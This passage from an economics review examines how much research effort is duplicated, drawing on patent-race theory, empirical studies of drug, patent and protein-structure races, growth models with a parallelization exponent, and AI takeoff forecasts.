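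Suppose one firm working alone would take four years on average to develop the vaccine and two to develop the drug, and the interest rate is 5%. With two firms, both would choose to work on the vaccine first. With three, each would do slightly better by switching to the drug while the other two stay on the vaccine. As the number of firms grows, each can expect to gain less from whichever project comes second, and being first matters more than working on the best project.

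Stronger patents do not solve either problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the crowding occurs because nobody owns an unsolved problem, and a patent covers only the solution. In Bryan and Lemus's model, a policy that steers research in the right direction must depend on what firms could have invented but did not, which a patent office never sees. According to an earlier abstract of their paper, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy. Bryan and colleagues suggest subsidies for the neglected projects, or antitrust exemptions that let rivals do research jointly.

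### When rivalry speeds up progress anyway

These results concern value for money, but forecasters care more about speed, and rivalry does much better on speed in the race models. In Loury's model, with the same numbers as before, a single firm with no rivals would spend $530 million and take 33 months on average. Four firms would together spend $3.7 billion and take six months. Society's net gain falls from $8.3 billion to $6.1 billion, but the invention arrives more than two years earlier.

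Rivalry can speed up progress even when the firms completely duplicate each other's research. Suppose the four firms spend the same amounts but all follow one approach, so that they succeed or fail together and three quarters of the spending is redundant. Each firm still spends more than a firm without rivals would, because it is afraid of losing. The invention would take 25 months, compared with 33 for the single firm.

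Rivalry also looks better if inventions are worth more to society than to the firms that make them. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return. If that holds in the example with up-front costs, the invention is worth $20 billion to society while the prize stays at $10 billion. The seven firms that enter then deliver 70% of the best attainable value, compared with 14% when the prize equaled the social value.

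Adding firms does not necessarily increase total research effort, however. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, built a model in which the number of research projects, and the effort spent on each, stay the same however many firms there are. The market also does less research than society would want. Under this model, merging rival labs would neither slow research nor save money on it, whereas in Loury's model it would do both. Theory alone cannot settle which result applies, because that depends on how firms respond to rivals.

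## Tests of racing in drug research, patents and biology, 1994 to 2025

Race models are hard to test because economists need to see the losers' work as well as the winner's, and firms rarely reveal projects that failed or came second. The few economists who have tested them mostly used records kept for other purposes, such as patent examiners' rejection letters.

### Whether drug companies match their rivals' spending

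Economics textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether drug companies behave this way. Ten large firms, which did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, gave them confidential figures on spending and results for individual research programs over more than 17 years. Cockburn later described the work in a chapter of *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, edited by Sussex and Marchant (1999).

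Cockburn compares a research race to the Klondike gold rush. Once word of gold gets out, everyone arrives at the same time, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works like this, rivals should increase their spending together after a scientific breakthrough, and one firm's success should make the others less productive.

Cockburn and Henderson found neither effect. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a program was its spending the year before. Rivals' spending levels were weakly correlated, but the correlation disappeared once the economists controlled for new scientific opportunities, which they measured partly using each year's 100 most-cited life sciences papers. Changes in rivals' spending were not correlated.

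Rivals' success seemed to help a firm's own research. Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity as important patents per research dollar, counting a patent as important if the firm filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. They took this as evidence that knowledge spills over from one firm to another.

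These results count against models in which every firm speeds up whenever a rival does, but they are weaker evidence that little research was duplicated. Cockburn mentions at least 12 ACE inhibitors, drugs that block the same enzyme, and most of them differ little in their effects. If each had its own patents, a measure based on patents would count all of them as successes, so a field full of near-copies would look highly productive. Some near-copies are useful, though, because patients respond differently to similar drugs.

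The finding about spending is probably weak evidence about AI labs. Drug companies keep a program's budget fairly steady for three to five years, whereas a lab can move its chips to another project much sooner, so labs may react to each other in ways that drug companies can't. The spillovers may also be weaker in AI, because labs keep most of their methods secret, while a drug patent discloses the molecule it protects.

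### Knowledge gained and customers lost

A rival's research helps a firm by creating knowledge the firm can use, but hurts it by leading to better products that take away its customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these effects by measuring how close US firms were in technology and, separately, in the markets they sold to. Research by one firm should mostly help another that uses similar technology but has different customers, and mostly hurt one that shares its customers but not its technology.

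Firms in the same field may all do well simply because the field has become more promising, which could look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, which give some firms a reason to spend more that is unrelated to new opportunities.

They found that the spillovers were larger than the losses from rivalry, and that the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. In a 2007 version of the paper, which covers 1980 to 2001, they also found both effects in three high-tech sectors they examined more closely.

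If most research merely repeated rivals' work, firms might still profit by winning customers, but society would gain little, so the social return would be below the private return. Duplication therefore can't be the main effect of research in the average US firm, but it could still be large. Suppose research without duplication would return four times as much to society as to the firm. If half of all research were redundant, society would still get twice the private return.

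Frontier AI labs are also unlike the average firm. Bloom and colleagues found that small firms' research has a lower social return because they tend to work in technological niches, where few others can use what they learn. The leading labs, by contrast, have similar technology and many of the same customers. The gains from rivals' research and the loss of customers to rivals should both be unusually large among them, so an average for US industry can't show which effect is larger for these labs.

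### Inventions filed twice within 18 months

The US patent office keeps a new application secret for 18 months by default, so a second firm that applies for the same invention during that time usually doesn't know about the first application. The patent examiner then rejects the second firm's overlapping claims for lack of novelty and cites the earlier filing. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, used these rejections to find races. They converted 4.2 million scanned documents from patent examiners into searchable text and looked for pairs of applications in which the examiner rejected claims in the later one because of the earlier one, filed less than 18 months before.

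In the study, 10% to 11% of all patents were in a race. The share was highest in computers, at 15.7%, followed by communications at 13% and semiconductors at 10.1%. It was lowest in biotechnology, at 4.9%.

The inventions in a patent race usually overlap without being identical. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on ways of detecting cardiac events, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies received patents, but the examiner refused part of what Pacesetter had claimed. About two thirds of losers, like Pacesetter, end up with a narrower patent. The other third abandon their applications, compared with about 12% of winners.

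If every race has two entrants, the patents that came second make up about 5% of all patents, or 8% of computer patents. The duplicated share of inventions must be smaller, since most losers keep some of their claims.

But these figures leave out firms that gave up before filing and inventions that firms kept secret instead of patenting. They also leave out repeats of older inventions, which can happen without a race. When Nicholas Woodman, the founder of the camera maker GoPro, tried to patent a wrist-worn camera harness, the examiner rejected many of his 47 claims because two other inventors had patented a similar harness in 1982.

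Computing is the closest of these fields to AI in subject matter, and its high rate suggests that AI labs often work on the same things at the same time. Thompson and Kuhn are unsure why the rate is so high. One possibility they raise is that computing patents need only a small inventive step, so more firms would be able to make each invention.

Patents limit duplication more than trade secrets do, partly because applications are published after 18 months, so rivals know to stop. A firm that loses a patent race also has a reason to do something different. Thompson and Kuhn compared winners and losers that filed within six months of each other, when who filed first was close to random. Winners did 14% more follow-on research, and their work stayed closer to the original invention than the losers' did, which suggests that losers were working around the patent. Hong (2024) argues in *Beyond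 the finish line* that losing a race leads a firm to pursue more innovation overall than winning does. An AI lab that is second to develop a secret method can still use it, so it has less reason to look for an alternative.

### Two teams working on one protein

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins must deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before a journal will publish it. The database keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted a race whenever one team deposited a structure before a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public.

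In 2013, for example, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited structures of the same enzyme complex one week apart. The Irvine team published first, in *Science*, while the Leiden team was still waiting for reviews of its paper. The Leiden team then acknowledged in that paper that the two results were essentially identical.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the database, or about 5%. Subtracting one winner for each race leaves 1,668 losing projects, which is 2.5% of the total.

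Losing a race hurts scientists less than they expect. The losing team's paper gets 21% fewer citations and is 2.6% less likely to be published at all. But when Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected to lose 59% of citations. Respondents also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Scientists who overestimate the penalty and the risk in this way will race harder than the rewards justify.

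The 2.5% figure covers only teams that lost in the last few months of a project. Scientists typically deposit a structure one to two years after they collect their data. If the hidden period lasts four months on average and a rival is equally likely to finish in any month, between 10% and 17% of projects would lose a race at some point between data collection and publication. On this rough calculation, the 2.5% figure misses most of the projects that lose, although Dasgupta and Maskin thought that such undercounting need not be severe.

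Some of the effort in those projects is still useful. Teams that lose the race before depositing their structure take 1.4 years longer to deposit it than teams that lose afterward. They use the extra time to add more structures and analyze what the protein does, and they often build on the winner's result.

Protein research resembles AI research in several ways. Projects are expensive but easy to imitate once someone has the answer, and historians of the field give this as the reason for its unusual secrecy. Nobody can patent a protein's natural structure, so scientists depend on secrecy until they publish. The main difference is that a protein has one correct structure, and most teams look for it with the same technique. AI labs may reach the same capability with different methods, in which case the second lab still learns something new.

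### Rushed work that someone has to repeat

Racing can also create duplicated work after the race is over. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether competition leads scientists to publish lower-quality protein structures. They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would get, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

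The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished their structures over two months faster, and those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures of quality. Important proteins might also be harder to work with, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. Among these groups, quality fell less as the importance of the protein rose, which suggests that competition explains at least part of the decline.

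Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was very likely to be working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein then put the same questions to more than 8,000 researchers, including physicists and social psychologists, and got similar answers in most fields.

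Improving a poor structure usually means starting again. In one example, a careful scientist would need a year to produce a good structure, but a scientist in a hurry publishes a worse one after six months. Anyone who wants the better version must still spend a full year on it, so the total is 18 months of work instead of 12.

Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse, assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure. At that price, the more than 150,000 structures in the database would cost about $18 billion, and repairs would account for roughly 13% to 37% of that total. The true share is probably lower, because solving a structure for the first time tends to cost more than repeating it.

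AI labs also rush, but they can often improve a method by changing some code and rerunning it, without growing a new crystal. This sort of waste should therefore be smaller for them in most experiments. It could still be large in a final training run, where correcting an early mistake may mean paying for much of the run again.

### Learning from rivals' failed drug trials

Drug trials are unusually public because companies have to register them and generally announce when they abandon a drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used these announcements to measure how much firms learn from each other's failures. He followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. All had reached phase II, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

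Firms abandoned about 1.2% of these projects in an average quarter. Krieger estimated how that rate changed in the two quarters after a rival's project failed:

| Rival's failed project | Change in the rate of abandonment |
| --- | --- |
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | more than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | up 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no clear change |

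In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

A rival's announcement probably influenced firms' decisions to abandon drugs, because Krieger found no rise in abandonment during the three quarters before it. An earlier rise would have suggested that drugs with the same mechanism were failing at about the same time without firms learning from each other.

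He estimates that without this learning, firms would have run their phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more. Avoiding those extra trQuarters freed over $2 billion for other uses. The increase is much smaller than in the earlier example of four teams and ten approaches, where hiding failures raised the number of tests by almost half. One reason is that only about a tenth of the drug projects ever had a rival fail with the same mechanism in the same disease.

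AI labs rarely announce failed experiments, so they miss most of these savings. The loss is probably well above 3.7%, because labs that build similar models for the same customers have many more close rivals to learn from than the typical drug project. Each wasted test takes less time than a drug trial, but AI labs run many more tests.

Krieger found signs that firms are more willing to pursue a risky project when rivals are testing the same mechanism, since a rival's failure will give them early warning. Publishing failed results may therefore prevent some repeated failures but also draw more firms toward the same approach.

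### Which field is closest to AI

Of the three fields, protein research is the best comparison for AI. It combines secrecy, high costs, easy imitation and a lack of patents, and its database includes some finished projects that never led to a paper. Computing patents are closer to AI in subject matter, but they show only what firms chose to disclose. Drug companies work under disclosure rules that don't apply to AI labs.

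Evidence from protein research suggests that between 2.5% and a little over a third of effort is duplicated, which would put the useful fraction u between about 63% and 97%. The lower duplication estimate counts only races that both teams finished, and the higher one comes from the upper estimate for repairs. For races lost at any stage, a better guide is 10% to 17% of projects, although the share of effort lost would be smaller.

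These figures come from a field in which nearly every result eventually becomes public, and a team that learns it has lost can change its plans. An AI lab might never find out that a rival already has the method it is working on, so u could be below this range in AI. None of these studies measured how duplication changes as total research effort grows, so they can't provide a value for λ.

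## Growth models put duplication into one exponent, 1995 to 2020

Records of drugs, patents and proteins show how often particular teams duplicate each other's work, but not how much faster a whole economy would advance with more research. Growth economists study that question by comparing an economy's total research effort with its technological progress. They represent the loss from duplication with a single exponent, λ.

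### Why Jones added the exponent

In Romer's growth model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of research (β = 0 and λ = 1 in the research production function), so an economy that doubled its researchers would grow twice as fast from then on. Jones objected in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that industrialized countries had several times as many researchers as before, but their growth had not sped up.

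Jones made β positive in the equation, so that progress gets harder as technology advances. He also raised research labor to a power λ between 0 and 1, because people doing research at the same time may duplicate each other's work. A positive β alone was enough to fit the historical record, so λ entered growth theory as a plausible assumption that the data did not require.

With β above zero, steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. Their share of the population can't rise forever, so growth in income per person ultimately depends on population growth, as Jones explains in a later survey.

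Small differences in λ matter a lot when effort changes:

| λ | Rate of progress if effort doubles | Effort needed to double the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times |

At λ = 0.5, one more researcher adds half as much to society's progress as the average researcher does. A company hiring that person wouldn't notice the shortfall, because it counts what it takes from rivals as a gain, as the firms in the race models do.

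### Whether duplication means there is too much research

Companies may do too much research for society's good if they ignore the duplication they cause. They also ignore the benefits to other people, which pushes them toward doing too little. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) weighed these effects with a thought experiment. Society gives up a dollar of consumption this year to do more research, then cuts research next year by enough to return the stock of ideas to its old path. The social return is the extra consumption next year, which comes from better technology and from the research society can skip.

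Economists had already estimated the returns to research by checking whether industries that spend more of their revenue on it have faster productivity growth. Six such studies found an average return of about 28% a year. Estimates that also count the benefit to industries buying the improved products are closer to 100%.

The studies made no allowance for duplication, so one might expect them to overstate the return. Jones and Williams showed that they slightly understate it. Repeated work adds to an industry's research spending but not to its productivity, so the waste has already lowered the estimate. The correct figure is

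social return = estimated return + (1 − λ) × growth rate of output

The last term appears because, when λ is below 1, each idea takes more research effort to produce as total effort grows, so society gains by producing it early.

Research should expand until its return falls to that of other investments. Jones and Williams put the return on other investments at 7%, the average real return on the stock market over a century. With a return to research of about 30%, the best level of spending is at least four times the actual level. Their calculation covers applied research in companies, not basic science.

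This method gives the net result of all the forces without showing how large each one is. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, therefore built a model of the US economy that includes four of them. They describe duplication as either accidental, as when two researchers unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or intentional, as in a patent race. They then calculated how research spending would change if companies took each effect into account:

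| Effect that companies ignore | Change in research spending if they didn't |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits to customers beyond the price they pay | +140% |
| Help to later researchers | +16% to +36% |
| Profits taken from makers of older products | −24% |
| Duplication | −25% at λ = 0.75, −50% at λ = 0.5 |

Duplication is usually the strongest reason for overspending in this model, but it has to be severe to outweigh the benefits to customers. In a typical version, companies spend 6.6% of output on research. The best share is 17% at λ = 1, 11.1% at λ = 0.5 and 6.5% at λ = 0.25. Companies therefore spend too little unless λ is about 0.25 or lower, or λ is fairly low and interest rates are well above 7%.

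Jones and Williams doubted that λ was so low. In their equations, the return that industry studies should find equals λ times productivity growth, divided by research spending as a share of output. Productivity grew by 1.25% a year. With a return of 30% and research spending of 2.2% of output, both of which they considered low,

λ = 0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.53

They treated a λ of about 0.5 as a lower bound. That bound depends on the accuracy of the industry studies, though. Industries with better opportunities may spend more on research and also grow faster, which would inflate both the estimated return and λ.

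They also knew of an estimate near 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum but distrusted it, partly because he had used patents, whose numbers showed no clear trend for most of the 20th century.

### A later average of 0.2

Kortum's figure was typical of later work. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined estimates from many studies in a meta-analysis and found an average λ of about 0.2, though the estimates varied widely. The average may be off because they also found some evidence of publication bias, which occurs when a study's results affect whether it is published.

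The estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research inputs by research workers, and lower when they use the whole population as a stand-in. They are also higher when a study includes links between countries, such as trade, or uses statistical methods meant to correct for reverse causation and measurement error. They are lower when the sample includes only rich countries.

Poor measurement could explain much of this pattern, because random errors in a measure of effort make effort look less important than it is. If errors account for half the variation in measured effort, a simple regression will give an estimate of about 0.2 when the true λ is 0.4. Population is a very rough measure of research effort, so low estimates from studies that use it are unsurprising.

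According to a footnote in the meta-analysis, such a low λ could reverse Jones and Williams's conclusion, in which case governments should tax research instead of subsidizing it. At λ = 0.2, the formula in their model puts the best level of research at about 5.4% of output, below the 6.6% that companies choose.

However, the 6.6% is the model's prediction. Recorded industry research averaged only 2.2% of US private output between 1957 and 1997, or 3.1% with government research included. Jones and Williams think official figures leave out a lot of research, but the figures would have to omit over 40% of it before actual spending exceeded 5.4%. A λ of 0.2 also fits badly with the industry studies. If λ were that low, they should have found a return of about 11%, but the lowest of the six estimates is 17%. The case for more research therefore probably holds even if λ is low.

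### Why long-run trends cannot separate λ from β

Kortum's estimate and Jones and Williams's bound are hard to reconcile partly because the main facts about growth fit almost any λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort rose while progress per researcher fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

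The title of their paper suggests a high β, but crowding among researchers could produce the same numbers:

- If λ is 1, further progress in chip density has become 18 times as hard.
- If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce achieves only what 4.2 times as many researchers would without crowding, so progress has become 4.2 times as hard.
- If λ is 0.2, progress has become only 1.8 times as hard, and crowding accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

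All three fit the record equally well. Effort and technology rose together, so the trend shows only their combined effect.

Data for the whole economy have the same problem. Jones and Williams use growth rates of 3.47% a year for industry research spending and 1.25% for productivity. For growth to stay steady at those rates, β must be 2.8 times λ. Each value of λ therefore implies a different strength of spillovers in their model, and every such pair fits the same historical growth rates.

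The versions give different forecasts when effort jumps. Suppose research spending suddenly doubles and then goes on growing at its old rate. With β set to match the trend, the equation gives:

| λ | β | Immediate change in the rate of progress | Gain in technology after 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2 times | 10% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.62 times | 7% | 21% | 28% |
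| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.41 times | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.15 times | 2% | 8% | 28% |

The gains are relative to the path technology would otherwise have followed. They all end at 28% because the eventual gain depends only on the ratio λ/β, which can be inferred from the trend. With a lower λ, the same gain takes longer to arrive.

This is a problem for anyone forecasting the effect of a rapid increase in research, such as the one takeoff modelers expect from AI. They need λ itself, and they can't estimate it from decades of smooth growth. A sudden change in research funding would be more informative if its cause were unrelated to new research opportunities.

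### Other reasons for a low λ

Even a reliable estimate of λ would not isolate duplication, because several things lower λ without anyone repeating anyone else's work. "Congestion" is therefore the better word, but economists have used the two terms loosely. Jones and Williams wrote of "congestion externalities" in their 1999 draft, but the abstract of the published version, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), has "duplication externalities". Neves and Sequeira (2018) list "duplication effect" as a keyword in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, although they average how quickly the returns to research inputs diminish.

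λ can be below 1 even if every project is different, because funders choose the most promising projects first. Suppose a project's value is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, so the hundredth-best project is worth a tenth as much as the best. Funding four times as many projects then yields only about twice the total value, which makes λ about 0.5.

Coordination also takes time. If each researcher loses 1% of the working week to every colleague on the team, a team of 10 does the work of 9.1 people and a team of 20 does the work of 16.2. Doubling the team raises output by 78%, equivalent to a λ of 0.83.

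Researchers may also have to share scarce equipment. If the rate of progress depends equally on people and laboratories, with an exponent of 0.5 on each, doubling only the people raises it by 41%, while doubling both doubles it. Similarly, if an AI lab added researchers but no chips, more people would have to share the same chips. Jones's 1995 equation counts labor, while Jones and Williams count all research spending, so the two exponents need not have the same value.

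A growing field may also have to hire less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. Earnings also became more unequal among graduates as college attendance grew, and in their model the growth in attendance accounts for almost the whole decline in ability.

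In a July 2026 update, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also found that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year. They caution that the newer inventors may have had less experience, or benefited less from it.

The number of researchers rose about sixfold from 1960 to 2017. If their average ability fell by 49%, effective research labor rose only about threefold. If β were known, an economist who measured research labor by headcount would calculate a λ of about 0.62, even if no two researchers had ever done the same work.

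Ekerdt and Wu keep this loss separate from λ. The loss depends on the share of workers who do research, so it stops growing once that share levels off, while the losses in λ continue as long as the number of researchers increases. Separating the two nearly doubles the long-run growth that standard models predict. This also matters for AI, because copies of one AI system are all equally able.

Finally, economists may measure research effort badly. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average wage of college-educated men to get an effective number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu object that average wages fall when average ability falls, so dividing by the average wage produces something close to a headcount. Company surveys also have gaps. Some fast-growing companies, such as Walmart, report no research. If surveys start to include work that companies were already doing, recorded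 effort rises with no additional progress, which makes λ look lower than it is.

### Whether a low λ means that most research is repeated

To see how much these other causes must matter, we can treat duplication as the only reason for a λ below 1. The useful fraction u would then have to fall in proportion to E^(λ−1) as effort E grew.

At λ = 0.2, a sixfold increase in researchers would cut u to 24% of its starting value. So at least 76% of US research in 2017 would have been repetition, even if there had been none in 1960. For computer chips, where the number of researchers rose 18-fold, at least 90% would have been repetition.

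Direct evidence from proteins and patents puts duplication at a little over a third of effort at most, far below the 76% implied by λ = 0.2. Those counts miss abandoned and secret projects, but they would have to miss most of the duplication for 76% to be right. An estimate of 0.2 must therefore be either too low or mostly caused by something other than duplication. A λ of 0.7 implies 42%, which is easier to believe.

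A high λ wouldn't show that duplication is rare, either. As in Price's chance model, λ depends on how the duplicated share of research changes as research grows, not on how large that share is.

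## Takeoff models treat the world's labs as one developer, 2023 to 2025

Like growth economists, takeoff modelers add up everyone's research effort into one number. Most of their models therefore make the single-developer assumption, treating all AI developers as one organization that shares every result. This simplification is reasonable for a national economy over decades, because most ideas eventually spread, but less so for a few AI labs over months, when each is hiding its methods from the others.

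Some models pool the world's research, while others include only one leading lab. What a model implies about duplication depends on whose research it takes as input and whose progress it estimates.

### Pooling the world's research

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, presents an early and detailed model. It estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model is "compute-centric" because it assumes that what AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the money spent on the run times the computing power each dollar buys times the efficiency of the software.

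In this takeoff model, spending on hardware or software research anywhere in the world adds to a common stock of progress, and whoever trains the largest AI model gets the benefit. A method that one lab discovers is therefore available to every other lab immediately.

Duplication can enter Davidson's model only through λ, the parallelization penalty. The model raises research inputs to the power λ before adding them to the cumulative total. Davidson's best guess for λ was 0.7.

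*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and the economy, goes further by having a single benevolent planner choose investment. This planner would never fund a second team just to take customers from the first, so the overspending that patent-race theory predicts can't occur in the model.

### The 2023 dispute over the exponent

In late 2023 a reviewer of Davidson's model argued that its exponent of 0.7 was far too high. The online version of the model cited a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu to support the exponent, but Besiroglu's estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.13, all below the average of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found across many fields.

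The reviewer also thought that AI research would be unusually wasteful because of who pays for it. If Apple and Microsoft both put full teams on the same innovation and both succeed, the second success doesn't advance the state of the art. The United States and China repeat each other's work because each considers AI vital to its security. Hype also attracts investors with no technical knowledge, who fund projects that had no chance of succeeding.

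With the model's best-guess settings, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045. Another forecaster found that the same change caused a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three with his own preferred ones. The reviewer agreed that the delay depends on the settings. With the aggressive settings, full automation arrives in 2027 at an exponent of 0.7, so slower research has less time to make a difference. Newer data on computing power and algorithms have since moved the model's forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

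The forecaster also doubted that AI was a special case. Many fields have secretive companies competing in several countries, and many have investors who don't know what they're doing. The reviewer accepted that the argument needed a comparison with other fields, but still expected AI to attract more money from naive investors than most. The forecaster conceded the point about hype but didn't expect it to change the results much.

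Davidson thought historical estimates were too low for his purpose for two reasons. First, when spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so some of the extra money buys no extra research. His investment figures already excluded that money because he based them on how fast the number of researchers could grow. Second, growing fields hire less able people, whereas copies of an AI system are all equally good. He acknowledged that 0.7 might still be too high.

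The most useful part of the exchange was about what the exponent should apply to. Suppose AI automates enough work that the same researchers get everything done twice as fast. The forecaster asked why a penalty for parallel work should apply at all in that case, since nobody has joined the field. In response to a similar objection, the reviewer said that giving every researcher a brilliant assistant would not stop rival firms from pursuing the same goals.

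Both were right, but about different quantities. If every lab carries out the same projects in half the time, the labs duplicate each other as much as before, but new results arrive twice as fast. Rivalry then keeps the useful fraction u low without reducing the gain from the speed-up. The reviewer had a good argument that u is low, but λ is low only if u falls as effort grows.

Duplication between labs can't push λ down to 0.1 for long, because u would have to fall by 46% with every doubling of total effort. If no lab repeats its own work, useful effort is at least as large as one lab's effort, so with five equal labs u can't fall below 20%. Suppose u falls from 60% to that minimum while total effort grows a thousandfold. Useful effort then grows 333-fold, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.84 if there are no other losses. A much lower λ would require a growing number of labs, or losses inside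 each lab.

Davidson later treated speed and numbers separately. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They use a λ of 0.6, while saying that they know of no good evidence for its value, and apply it only to the number of copies. They also assume that half of software progress comes from cognitive labor and half from computing power for experiments. In one of their estimates,

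- 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times as fast,
- 30 times the thinking speed makes it 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast,
- and the two together make it about 15 times as fast.

If they had applied λ to thinking speed as well, the total would have been 7.7, so the answer to the forecaster's question changes this estimate by a factor of two. Extra copies contribute less in Trammell's model because it caps what parallel work can achieve.

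### Why a constant useful fraction drops out

The research production function shows when duplication affects a forecast. If only the useful part of effort, u × E, produces progress, then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (u × E)^λ

where θ is the constant that sets the units. Taking u out of the bracket gives

growth rate of A = (θ × u^λ) × A^(−β) × E^λ

If u is constant, u^λ is also constant and can be combined with θ. Forecasters choose θ to match the recent pace of progress, so they don't need to know u. Useful effort also grows at the same rate as total effort, so u doesn't affect the steady rate of progress.

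The test for a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on u either. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is c × A, where c depends on the number of chips, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ × (u × c)^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth still speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that θ changes growth only quantitatively, whereas r can change its character. A constant u, like θ, changes growth only quantitatively.

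A one-time change in u does affect the speed of progress. If labs started sharing everything and u rose from 60% to 100%, useful effort would be 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as large. Progress would then be 1.67^0.7 = 1.43 times as fast at λ = 0.7, but only 1.11 times as fast at λ = 0.2.

As long as people do the research, this gain fades, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose total effort doubles every year. Raising u from 60% to 100% then increases useful effort as much as about nine months of that growth. Technology would gradually move ahead of its old path, but never by more than about nine months.

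Once AI does the research, the amount of duplication changes only the speed of progress. With a λ of 0.7, labs stuck at a u of 60% would make the same advances in the same order as labs that shared everything, but each advance would take 1.43 times as long.

The result changes if u falls as effort grows. If every tenfold increase in effort halves u, u is proportional to E^(−0.3), so the exponent on effort falls from λ to about 0.7λ, and the explosion test uses 0.7λ/β instead of λ/β. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, which also allows for the role of experiments, is 1.2. A fall in u at this rate, beyond any already reflected in their data, would reduce r to 0.84, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

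### Counting the same duplication twice

Most estimates of λ and r are based on total effort, including the duplicated part, so they already reflect past changes in duplication. For example, if u halved the last time effort grew tenfold, and research has no other losses, an economist who knew only total effort would estimate a λ of about 0.7.

Now suppose the same change is about to happen again. For a given level of difficulty, a forecaster could calculate the change in the rate of progress in three ways:

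| Method | Calculation | Rate of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort with the estimated λ | 10^0.7 | 5 times |
| Useful effort with no other losses | (10 × 0.5)^1 | 5 times |
| Useful effort with the estimated λ | (10 × 0.5)^0.7 | 3.1 times |

The last method counts the duplication twice and underestimates progress by 38%. This mistake is easy to make with takeoff models because λ values like 0.6 and 0.7 are meant to cover every kind of loss from parallel work. Anyone who adds a falling u to such a model should first raise λ to remove the duplication it already includes.

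The earlier calculation of the gain from sharing has a related problem because it assumes that a λ of 0.7 reflects only losses that would remain if labs shared everything. If part of the shortfall below 1 comes from labs increasingly repeating each other's work as they grow, sharing would remove that part too. The gain would then be larger than 1.43 times, up to 1.67 times if duplication between labs were the only loss.

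### Estimates for a field, forecasts for one company

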